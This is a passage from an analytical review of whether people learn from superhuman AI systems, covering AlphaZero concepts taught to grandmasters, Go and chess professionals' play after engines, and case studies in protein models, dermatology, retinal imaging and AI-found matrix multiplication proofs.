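The researchers first filtered the vectors by testing whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, they searched for other positions where it also scored the preferred line higher throughout, and called these positions prototypes. The student was an earlier training version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. It trained on some prototypes by copying the finished program's move probabilities, and the researchers tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

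For comparison, other students practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students taught with prototypes improved more on the concept they had studied. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. But they also improved more on random positions, so they evidently learned something about strong play in general as well as the concept.

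The second filter asked whether the concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues took positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, ran both through the network and extracted a set of basic activation patterns from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from either set:

$$\text{novelty} = \lVert v - \hat{v}_{\text{human}} \rVert^2 - \lVert v - \hat{v}_{\text{AlphaZero}} \rVert^2$$

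The two v̂ terms are the best reconstructions from k patterns of each kind. A positive score means the patterns from AlphaZero's games give the more accurate reconstruction. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 1.7% of the original vectors passed both filters.

"Novel" here means rare in grandmasters' games, so a grandmaster may already know a "novel" idea but seldom get a chance to use it. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may tilt the comparison in their favour. Schut and colleagues offer separate evidence that AlphaZero has something to teach, reporting that its games produce more varied activations than human games do. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for human games. The difference of about 5% is suggestive, but more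 varied activations don't necessarily mean more knowledge.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept before teaching and normally four new ones afterwards. The study had three phases:

1. The grandmaster tried to find the best continuation in each puzzle.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
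3. The grandmaster tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers never named or described a concept. They randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
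| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16 puzzles (44%). Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

### One concept learned and one not

On one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. Schut and colleagues show two of the puzzles the grandmaster missed at first.

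In one position, the grandmaster plays a bishop to e3, a natural developing move, while AlphaZero plays it to g5. This provokes Black into attacking the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. A few moves later, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count trades nine points of material for six. White stands better after the trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

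In the other puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move that supports a pawn sacrifice right in front of White's king five moves later. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster could explain the queen move well but called the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by placing pieces better. They concede that it isn't obvious exactly what unites the puzzles or why AlphaZero's network treats them as one concept. Their description would fit many games between strong human players, but the combination seems new, as does considering it in positions where a trained player would look elsewhere. They also mapped how the vector relates to known concepts and found links to space (room for one's pieces) and to recapturing material. These links clarify the concept a little but are still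 far from a rule that anyone could follow.

The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues) also discusses a concept the grandmasters did not learn, which was to prioritize space over material. Strong players already know that space can be worth a pawn, so the difficulty may be in judging when it is. But with so few puzzles, the failure could also be bad luck. The researchers mention that uneven puzzle difficulty and overthinking may also have affected scores.

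### How much of the gain came from the concepts

Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study. They are right to be cautious, because even if every puzzle counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point gain runs from roughly 4 to 40 points. Without the first grandmaster, the combined score went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a difference that could easily be chance.

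The paper makes the gain look more certain than this. It reports an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles imply one of at least 0.32. The gain would still be significant at the usual 5% level, but with a p-value of about 0.02 at best.

The grandmasters had to solve different puzzles before and after teaching, since they could have remembered the answers to repeated ones. The puzzles were assigned at random, so neither set should be systematically easier. But with four puzzles per concept, a single unusually hard one changes a score by 25 percentage points. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so other grandmasters' results can't be used to identify the hard puzzles. The researchers varied the concepts to test as many as possible,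 since they couldn't know in advance which ones people could learn.

More seriously, the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned in the second phase only that the obvious move was usually wrong in this test, and then looked for something stranger. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that top players search for non-obvious ideas all the time, so such a hint should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. This is reasonable but not very reassuring, because the same players solved only a quarter of the puzzles before they saw AlphaZero's answers.

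The human study lacks a control that the experiment with student networks had. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines in random positions and then taken the same final test. The networks learned something general from the prototypes, so people probably did too. General knowledge of AlphaZero's style is useful, particularly for someone who needs to predict its moves, but it would not show that people had learned 13 separate concepts.

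The study scored grandmasters on whether their moves matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is much stronger than people but, unlike an endgame database, it can be wrong, so a grandmaster's different move may sometimes have been just as good. The scores therefore show how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero in difficult positions. The study did not measure whether they played better chess afterwards, and it had no later test of whether they remembered what they had learned.

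Teaching by example also has drawbacks, because without a stated rule nobody can check what a grandmaster learned from the puzzles, and the grandmaster can't easily pass it on. The researchers had good reasons for choosing it, since puzzles are a standard way to train chess players and any description in words would make a new concept sound like old ones. They published the prototypes but withheld individual answers for privacy, so another group could run the missing control with other strong players but can't reanalyse the original results.

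### Putting an engine's play into words

Later studies have tried to add the missing verbal descriptions, usually with language models. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested whether such descriptions help people play. For each puzzle, they used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to find the best moves and the answers to the opponent's three strongest replies at each turn. The language model o3 then turned this branching plan into a short text.

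Thirty university students then solved puzzles from a chess book with no help, with the book's solution or with o3's text. The score was the estimated chance of winning from the final position. The opponent always played the engine's first choice in the easier version of the test, and whichever of three strong replies the student handled worst in the harder version.

| Help given | Harder version | Easier version |
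|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Solution from the book | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| Text by o3 | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| Engine's best play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

With o3's text, the students closed 56% of the gap to the engine in the easier version but only 27% in the harder one. The text conveyed the main line fairly well and the alternatives less well. This matters for evaluation because a reader who can repeat the main line may seem to understand a plan until the opponent departs from that line.

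These students had a description of the puzzle they were solving, so the experiment measured how well people follow instructions, whereas the grandmaster study tested what players could do in a new position without help. The students were also far weaker players than the grandmasters. Most of those who gave an online rating were below 1300, judging by the groups that Cui and colleagues describe. The engine's advice in a children's tactics book is also unlikely to contain anything new to chess.

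Cui and colleagues also tested which part of a description helps players, using language models as the players. A list of the concepts involved, such as "fork", did not help o3, whose score went from 0.622 to 0.611. A text based on the engine's lines raised its score to 0.813, and the raw list of lines raised it to 0.851. Concept names helped a weaker model somewhat. A strong player apparently learns little from a concept's name about what to do next, which may be why Schut and colleagues' grandmasters could learn concepts without names.

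Press and Golubev test explanations differently, by checking whether the idea in an explanation applies to new positions. A language model sees four positions that follow from a good move and four that follow from a worse one, and must write a short program that detects a feature found only in the first group. The program is then tested on 24 new positions in three groups. One group consists of eight positions that closely resemble the good ones but have lost the advantage. The program's score is its accuracy on the group it handles worst.

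Eight language models averaged between 3% and 17% when asked directly. Many of their features were incidental details of the position, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". Such an explanation can be fluent and true of the position but still teach nothing that applies elsewhere. Press and Golubev then had each model build a library of features over 100 rounds, keeping only those more common in winning positions than in losing ones. Choosing explanations from this library raised the scores to between 17% and 30%.

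Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred those from the library 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 71%), so the preference is uncertain. Nobody tested whether the explanations improved anyone's play. Many of the library's features were standard ones, such as extra material or the pair of bishops. The method explains an engine's moves in terms that players already use, whereas Schut and colleagues were looking for knowledge that those terms don't cover.

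Another approach is to build a single model that both plays and explains. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) introduces one called QUEEN and argues that the quality of an explanation depends on the quality of the move. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, built a similar model for Go, called LoGos. They first trained it on ten million positions analysed by the Go engine KataGo, 100,000 pieces of commentary, and examples of step-by-step reasoning from mathematics and programming. They then rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo rated highly and for estimating the chance of winning accurately.

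LoGos discusses the position in words before it moves, and it plays about as well as human professionals. Its smaller version chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88% of test positions, against 34% for the best general-purpose model tested. But the reward depended only on the move, the estimate and the format of the answer, not on whether the reasoning was true or caused the move. LoGos may therefore have learned to write plausible commentary alongside good moves. Professionals also have less to learn from LoGos than from KataGo, because LoGos plays only at about their level.

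### How the five predictions fare

Results so far support the prediction that only a small, selected part of a system's advantage will transfer. The grandmasters' puzzle scores rose from 25% to 47%, closing about 29% of the gap to AlphaZero, which scores 100% by definition. The puzzles covered only the few concepts that survived both filters, and some of the gain may be due to chance or to a general hint about AlphaZero's style.

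We can't tell from these studies whether average agreement overstates learning. Schut and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only difficult positions, where the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero a quarter of the time before teaching. In ordinary positions, where the best move is often clear, agreement would presumably have been much higher both before and after teaching.

Machine scores have a mixed record of predicting what humans learn. All 13 concepts had passed the test with student networks, but the grandmasters did not improve on five of them. The test may still be a useful filter, since we don't know how concepts that failed it would have done with the grandmasters. In the harder version of Cui and colleagues' test, o3 played better with text it had written than with the book's solutions, while the students gained slightly more from the book. The students' difference is small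 enough to be chance, but it gives no reason to replace human learners with models.

The grandmaster study has little bearing on whether long explanations do harm, because it used no written explanations. It does complicate the prediction that a shared vocabulary matters most, because the grandmasters improved without being given any new terms. However, they already had decades of chess concepts, which they could use to describe AlphaZero's plans after seeing them. Schut and colleagues suspect that only experts at the frontier can learn this way and that other people may need a different kind of teaching. Overseers who are not world-class experts in the system's field would be in the second group.

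## How Go, chess and backgammon players changed after superhuman programs

The AlphaZero study involved four grandmasters, too few to tell how often people learn from a superhuman program. Game archives can show whether professional players as a group improved after strong programs arrived, although nobody randomly assigned players to study with or without a program.

The earliest case is TD-Gammon, a backgammon neural network that Gerald Tesauro of IBM built in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself and became roughly as strong as the best people. On opening rolls such as 4-1, experts had long favoured "slotting", which leaves a single checker exposed on a valuable point in the hope of securing it next turn. TD-Gammon rated advancing one of the two rearmost checkers higher. Tesauro reported in 1995 that experts had come to agree and had largely abandoned the slot. The program's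 knowledge did transfer to people here, but it concerned one small decision, and the evidence is the account of the program's own author.

### Seventy years of professional Go

Go is a much clearer test. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Until 2015, professionals easily beat every program. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. From 2017, anyone could download a superhuman program.

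*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.86 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For every position, the Go engine KataGo chose the move it rated best and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the player made. The quality of the player's move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the player's gives 49%, the quality is 97.

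The researchers measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that created a sequence that appears in no earlier game in the archive. The earlier that move came, the higher the novelty score.

The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Novelty also jumped. It had been drifting down because a growing archive of games makes it harder to be the first to play a move. Ordinary moves improved by an average of 0.60 percentage points. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so these gains add up to roughly 18 points in the engine's estimate. The first new move of each game improved by 1.11 points. Such moves had been 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones, and the gap shrank to 0.09.

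The paper's title attributes more of the improvement to novelty than these figures support. Only one move per game counts as new, so new moves account for about 3% of the total improvement. Novel openings may also have led to positions that players handled better, but the analysis doesn't test this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

### Did players just memorise the engine's moves?

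Shin and colleagues checked this in several ways. They removed the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and the remaining moves still improved after 2016. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's choice improved too. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the archive, dated just before AlphaGo's arrival so that human copies of them would no longer count as new.

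They conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, which is right if it means memorising whole games. But Go players also memorise local sequences, particularly in the corners, and these recur in games that are otherwise different. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives the example of two games, from 1916 and 2017, that diverge at the fourth move but later contain the same sequence of five moves. Memorising such a sequence could improve a player's moves in a position that nobody had seen before.

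Professionals do study such sequences. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, first rediscovered the standard human corner sequences and then dropped some in favour of its own, which have since become the norm in top competitions. Removing the moves that match KataGo's is the best answer to this objection, but it would miss moves that a player remembered from KataGo's second choice or another engine's first. Players probably improved both by remembering patterns and by judging better when to use them.

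The 40% figure also supports the prediction that average agreement overstates learning. Because most of the games in the archive predate AlphaGo, much of that agreement can't have come from studying the program.

### Learning by comparison

These professionals learned mostly by comparing their own moves with an engine's, and nobody gave them rules extracted from a network. The engine displays several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation. A player can enter a different move and see how much it lowers the chance of winning and how the engine would respond. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player in 2020, said that players used to replay games together and debate which move had been the mistake. Now they settle the question by looking for a fall in the chance of winning, such as from 60% to 40%.

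*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used 1.36 million moves by Korean Go professionals to study whether being able to analyze positions with a program matters. After AlphaGo's victory, players could study its published games but could not use it to analyze other positions, and their moves barely improved. Their first 50 moves in a game improved markedly after October 2017, when the open-source engine Leela Zero appeared and developers began to build study tools on such engines.

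South Korean players doing compulsory military service had little access to engines, so they provided a comparison group. After the open-source engines came out, the other players improved by 0.28 points per move relative to the conscripts (standard error 0.09). When only AlphaGo's games were available, the difference was 0.08 points (standard error 0.13). Conscripts also play less, but a similar comparison for players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, showed no significant effect of service itself.

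The researchers conclude that people learn from an AI's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. That may be too strong, because the two estimates are not clearly different and players' study tools show more of the engine's output, such as evaluations and continuations, without giving reasons. The main advantage may have been that players could ask about their own mistakes.

In this respect they worked like TREPAN, except that the resulting pattern stayed in the player's head. Extracted rules are evidently not necessary for transfer when learners are already experts, have years to practise and can get a score for any move within seconds. Many fields offer no such feedback, and rules might be more useful there. Even in Go, nobody has compared professionals who study only with an engine to those who also receive extracted rules. Players have put some of the lessons into words,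 in books such as *Fuseki Revolution: How AI Has Changed Go*, and the effect of the books can't be separated from that of the engines in the archives.

### Who gained, and in which part of the game

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when the first superhuman Go engine became publicly available, the average move was 2.47 points worse than the engine's best. Afterwards the gap was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of 31%. In the researchers' trend model, the improvement was 0.22 points in the first full quarter and grew by about 0.12 points each quarter after that.

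Players younger than about 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, and their win rate against older opponents rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to younger players being more willing and able to use the engines, though the researchers had no records of which players used one. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. Professionals of all levels improved, and the gap to the engine shrank by up to 45% for the top tenth of players and up to 49% for the weakest.

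The gains came mostly in the opening. Young players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. The first 30 moves account for 0.034 of that 0.050, so the extra improvement over the next 150 moves was only about 0.02 points per move, a tenth of what it was in the opening. Shin, Kim and Kim also found no improvement between moves 51 and 140, although the gap between players and the engine was widest in the middle of the game.

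Engines seem to help players most in the opening because openings recur from game to game, so a lesson from one applies to the next, whereas middle-game positions rarely repeat. Choi and colleagues suggest instead that players are most uncertain in the opening. If repetition is the better explanation, the knowledge that transfers most easily from a system to its overseers is about recurring situations, though overseers may need its help most in unusual ones.

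### Why chess shows no sudden jump

Chess computers were useful long before they were superhuman. Choi and colleagues describe a study by Gaessler and Piezunka that compared Western European players, who could get chess computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who could get them only from 1989. The computers helped only players who were weaker than the machines. Gaessler and Piezunka think the computers mainly served as practice partners, which were otherwise in short supply.

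Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players between 1985 and 2021. The quality of these decisions rose steadily, except that the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s. The neural-network engines that followed AlphaZero had no significant effect on the best players.

Some of those players did change their style. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player". The magazine New In Chess describes tournament games in which he followed AlphaZero's practice of pushing the pawn on the edge of the board towards the opponent's king. A player can evidently adopt a machine's ideas without measurably improving the average quality of elite play.

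Chess and Go probably differ because chess players already had strong engines to learn from. By the early 2000s, chess professionals could no longer beat the best engines on ordinary computers, well over a decade before AlphaZero's successors improved on those engines. Go professionals went from programs too weak to learn from to superhuman ones in about two years.

### Testing other explanations

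Engines might have helped Go players by giving them stronger opponents to practise against, as in Gaessler and Piezunka's study. Choi and colleagues looked for this effect after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program, and found no improvement. But Crazy Stone was far weaker than professionals, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from practising against a superhuman opponent. Professionals themselves emphasise reviewing games more than practising against engines.

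A change in who plays professionally is a less likely explanation for the rise, because Choi et al. and Shin et al. both compared players with their own earlier records.

An engine may also rate players highly for imitating its style, whether or not the imitation wins games, but some evidence counts against this. In the Korean data, winners' moves were closer to the engine's standard than losers' moves, by an average gap of 3.43 points compared with 3.88. The young players who improved most in Choi and colleagues' data also won more often.

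Engines very likely caused most of the improvement in Go openings. None of these comparisons is decisive alone, but the timing and the differences by access, age and country all support this conclusion.

### Whether the changes lasted

The data on the quality of Go play end in 2021, when the improvement was still there. Evidence about later years concerns style. Beheim studied 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024 and measured how much the choice of the first two moves changed each year. The rate of change spiked in 2018 and then returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no new families of openings appeared. Players may have finished adjusting rather than lost what they had learned. They had less to change than many expected, because programs that had never seen a human game arrived at openings similar to those humans already played.

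Researchers disagree about whether play has become more uniform. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues studied professional games from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge but reduced diversity. Beheim found that the first two moves became moderately more varied after AlphaGo, but that players used fewer continuations in one of the most popular families of openings.

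In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "tension" in professional games up to 2026. Tension is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on one another, so a single move can affect several parts of the board. It peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its old level and closer to that of engines.

This is weaker evidence of learning than the title suggests. Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues link this to programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were much weaker than professionals, so something else may have started the trend. High tension also doesn't by itself indicate skill, since beginners' games have the most. In balanced positions, professionals' error rates still climb steadily through the late middle game, while engines' error rates seem to stay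 low.

### The remaining gap

Go players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference d between two ratings:

$$\text{expected score of the weaker side} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

According to Beheim, no human Go player has exceeded a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A difference of 1,285 points implies that the human would win about one game in 1,600. This is only a rough guide to the present gap, because AlphaGo Zero earned its rating against other programs and dates from 2017. People have beaten strong Go programs with an attack that exploits a weakness in them, but in ordinary play even the best professional has practically no chance. Professionals have cut their average error in the first 30 moves by almost a third, but this does little to improve their chances, because most of the game is still to come and they have improved far less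 in the rest of it.

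## Case reports from biology, medicine and mathematics

Learners outside games rarely have an engine to check their ideas against. Case reports from other fields differ widely in how far the transfer of knowledge got: whether the machine found something that experts did not know, whether people could state it, and whether they then did better on new cases.

### Features in a protein language model

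Protein language models learn from proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, much as ordinary language models learn from text. *InterPLM* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for readable features in these models. The researchers compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a curated database of what is known about individual proteins. They could interpret 2,548 features per layer using Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with only 46 of the layer's own units.

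Some of this 55-fold difference arises because an autoencoder has many more features than the layer has units, which gives it more chances of a match. A larger problem for anyone hoping to learn from the model is that features can only match concepts already in the database. The 2,548 features are therefore good evidence that the model represents known biology in a readable form, but they are the wrong place to look for new biology.

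A feature that usually marks a certain annotation is sometimes active on a protein without that annotation, and the researchers used such cases to identify annotations missing from the database. Each missing annotation identified this way is new knowledge about a single protein, expressed in terms biologists already use. A biologist can state it in a sentence and test it in a laboratory.

The researchers also had a language model write descriptions of features. These were good at predicting which proteins would activate a feature strongly, even when Swiss-Prot had no matching annotation, so some features might correspond to concepts that biologists have not named yet. But a feature can have no biological importance even if its description predicts its activity perfectly. The autoencoders even found features for individual amino acids when the model's embeddings (its numerical codes for them)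 had been randomised, so a readable feature may reflect patterns in the data that the model never learned. Steering partly addresses this problem, because changing the activity of chosen features changed the model's predictions in a targeted way, which suggests that the model uses those features.

The third question remains open for proteins. *InterPLM* measured matches, descriptions and steering, but did not test whether biologists annotate new proteins better after learning a feature. Such a test seems feasible. A comparison group could study the same example proteins without the feature's description.

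### A cue around the edge of a skin lesion

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, ran a test with learners. Their network sorted photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses and outperformed most human raters. In earlier work, they had traced part of the machine's advantage to pigmented actinic keratosis, a growth caused by long exposure to the sun, which people often misdiagnosed.

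Tschandl and colleagues sensibly started with cases where a neural network diagnosed skin lesions correctly and people did not. They then made heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the network most. For actinic keratoses, the network relied more on the skin around the lesion than it did for other diagnoses. Ultraviolet damage causes these lesions, so the surrounding skin is always damaged too, which is not necessarily true of the other diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues suspect that people concentrate on the lesion and miss this clue.

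An overseer could easily have misread the same heatmap as a fault. Image networks are notorious for relying on accidental background features, and a network that uses the area outside the lesion seems to be doing that. The researchers recognised the clue as valid because they already knew what causes the disease. The network drew attention to a known fact about skin that people were failing to use, rather than revealing a new one.

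The lesson was to look for chronic sun damage in the background. After medical students learned it, the share of actinic keratoses they diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3% (189 people took part). When other raters, mostly doctors, saw the network's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy on this kind of lesion rose by 31.5 percentage points. The advice seems to have improved accuracy roughly half as much as seeing the network's probabilities did, though the comparison is loose because the groups differed in experience.

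The advice to look for sun damage also keeps working if the network fails, so a student who follows it is not exposed to the risk of being misled by faulty output. Tschandl and colleagues tested that risk in another part of the study by altering the network's output to favour a random wrong diagnosis whenever it would have been right. Raters who had gained a median of 9.5 points from the genuine output lost 6.3 points with the altered one, which misled experts as well as beginners.

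The students' result may overstate how much the teaching helped. It compares the same people before and after teaching, so some of the gain could come from practice. It also counts only lesions that were actinic keratoses, so a student who gave that diagnosis more often would score higher while misdiagnosing more of the other lesions.

Judging a photograph also differs from examining a patient. The commentary *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026) points out that studies of this kind use lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed, and that public image collections contain too many pictures of lighter skin. A cue that depends on seeing sun damage might well work differently on darker skin.

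### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists cannot tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, but neural networks can. The skill has little clinical use, since doctors already know their patients' sex. It is nevertheless an excellent subject for an experiment, because the right answers are available and the experts start with no ability at all. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used it to look for features that they could teach:

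1. They developed a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They studied visualisations of what influenced its answers and wrote down 14 specific hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ.
3. They measured all 14 differences in 100 new photographs. Nine were statistically significant.
4. They measured those nine again in 400 further photographs, with a correction for the number of tests. Five held up.

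Male eyes had longer networks of blood vessels with more nodes and branches. Vessels also covered more of the upper quadrant on the temple side of the male retina, and the area around the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) was darker.

The fourth step makes this list credible. If men's and women's eyes did not differ, 14 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive 51% of the time. Delavari and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Yamashita and colleagues compared about 40 measurements in a single data set without allowing for the risk of false positives from multiple tests.

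They then taught the five features to 26 ophthalmologists in a brief session. Beforehand, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise. Afterwards, their scores improved by 2.63 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large. This number depends on how much scores vary as well as how much they rise, so it can't be converted directly into extra eyes classified correctly. As with the medical students, the comparison is with the same people's earlier scores. But practice alone is a less likely explanation here, because these experts had looked at retinas for years without learning to tell the patient's sex.

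A formula from Yamashita's group gives a rough idea of how much of a network's ability such features could account for. The formula combines the group's measurements and was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen male eye and a randomly chosen female eye in the right order. Guessing gives 50%. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, the formula reached 77.9%, while networks have reached 93% and 97%. (Delavari and colleagues quote the 77.9% as accuracy, not AUROC.) The formula therefore recovers about 60–65% of the networks' advantage over guessing.

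That estimate mixes different groups of patients, and networks are also less accurate on data from sources they weren't trained on. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one whose accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data. A formula computed from exact measurements also overstates how well a doctor could do by eye. Still, the estimate suggests that a fair part of what networks detect in a retina can be put into words, though a fair part of it can't yet.

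The answer to all three questions is yes for Delavari's study, and it is the clearest success among these cases. In Zhou's terms, though, it is extraction *using* a network. Delavari and colleagues used the visualisations only as inspiration and relied on new photographs for proof. The five differences are facts about eyes, and the statistics do not show that the network relies on any of them. A doctor who has learned them can read a retina better but has no particular insight into when the network will go wrong.

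### Three products for the price of two

In mathematics, a model can output its knowledge as a proof. People can then check the written reasoning without extracting anything from the model's weights, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes how a model generated the arguments while people helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules.

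Matrix multiplication is the best case for comparing checking with understanding. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Large matrices can be split repeatedly into four blocks, and the saving applies at every level, so the total falls to about n^2.81 (log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81). Decades of further work brought the exponent down to about 2.371.

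On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released a model's proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4, according to the timeline in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). Unusually, the proof showed that faster methods exist without constructing one. Four weeks later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit construction, starting from a lemma in OpenAI's paper.

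The central idea is simple enough to try by hand. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by three others, P₁, P₂ and P₃, using only two multiplications. We multiply A by P₁ − zP₂ and by P₂ − zP₃, then shift the second result by one place and add:

$$A(P_1 - zP_2) + zA(P_2 - zP_3) = AP_1 - z^2AP_3$$

The middle terms cancel. If A = 3 + 2z and the other three are the plain numbers 5, 1 and 4, the two multiplications give 15 + 7z − 2z² and 3 − 10z − 8z². Shifting the second result by one place and adding it to the first gives 15 + 10z − 12z² − 8z³. The first two terms are 5A, and the last two, with their signs changed and moved back two places, are 4A. Subtracting the first result from 5A leaves 3z + 2z², which is A shifted by one place, so the two multiplications give all three products.

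On its own this saves nothing, as Pass explains, because the polynomials being multiplied have become longer. But in a longer chain, the first and last products end up with a gap between them, and the central part of one more product fits into it. A chain of c multiplications then yields c + 2 results, while each input grows by a single coefficient. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and turns it into a method for matrices, whose exponent can come as close as desired to

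$$\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{\log\left(1 + \frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1 + \frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

| Chain length c | Exponent approached |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.000 |
| 5 | 2.495 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

A chain of ten already improves on every result from 1969 to the summer of 2026. For large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. A reader can see from this where the number comes from, which checking alone would not have shown. The method is useless in practice because its hidden constants are enormous.

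Other mathematicians learned different things from the same proof. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) broke it into a handful of ingredients and a few rules for combining them. Their version extends OpenAI's bound from the complex numbers to every field (any number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). They also treated rectangular matrices. For example, multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes barely more than n⁴ operations, which is close to the minimum because the answer has n⁴ entries. Finally, they proved that no combination of these ingredients can bring the bound below 9/4, which shows that they understood the method rather well.

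The answer to all three questions is again yes, with specialists as the learners and new theorems as the new cases. However, the theorems are weaker evidence about unaided human ability than the ophthalmologists' test, because we don't know how much of the follow-up work on matrices people did without AI. In the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the leading complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) remarks that the use of AI in another new result in the field was too ordinary to surprise anyone.

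### Checked first, understood later

On 24 November, OpenAI released a second proof, 111 pages long, that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can do better. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. Aaronson had not expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

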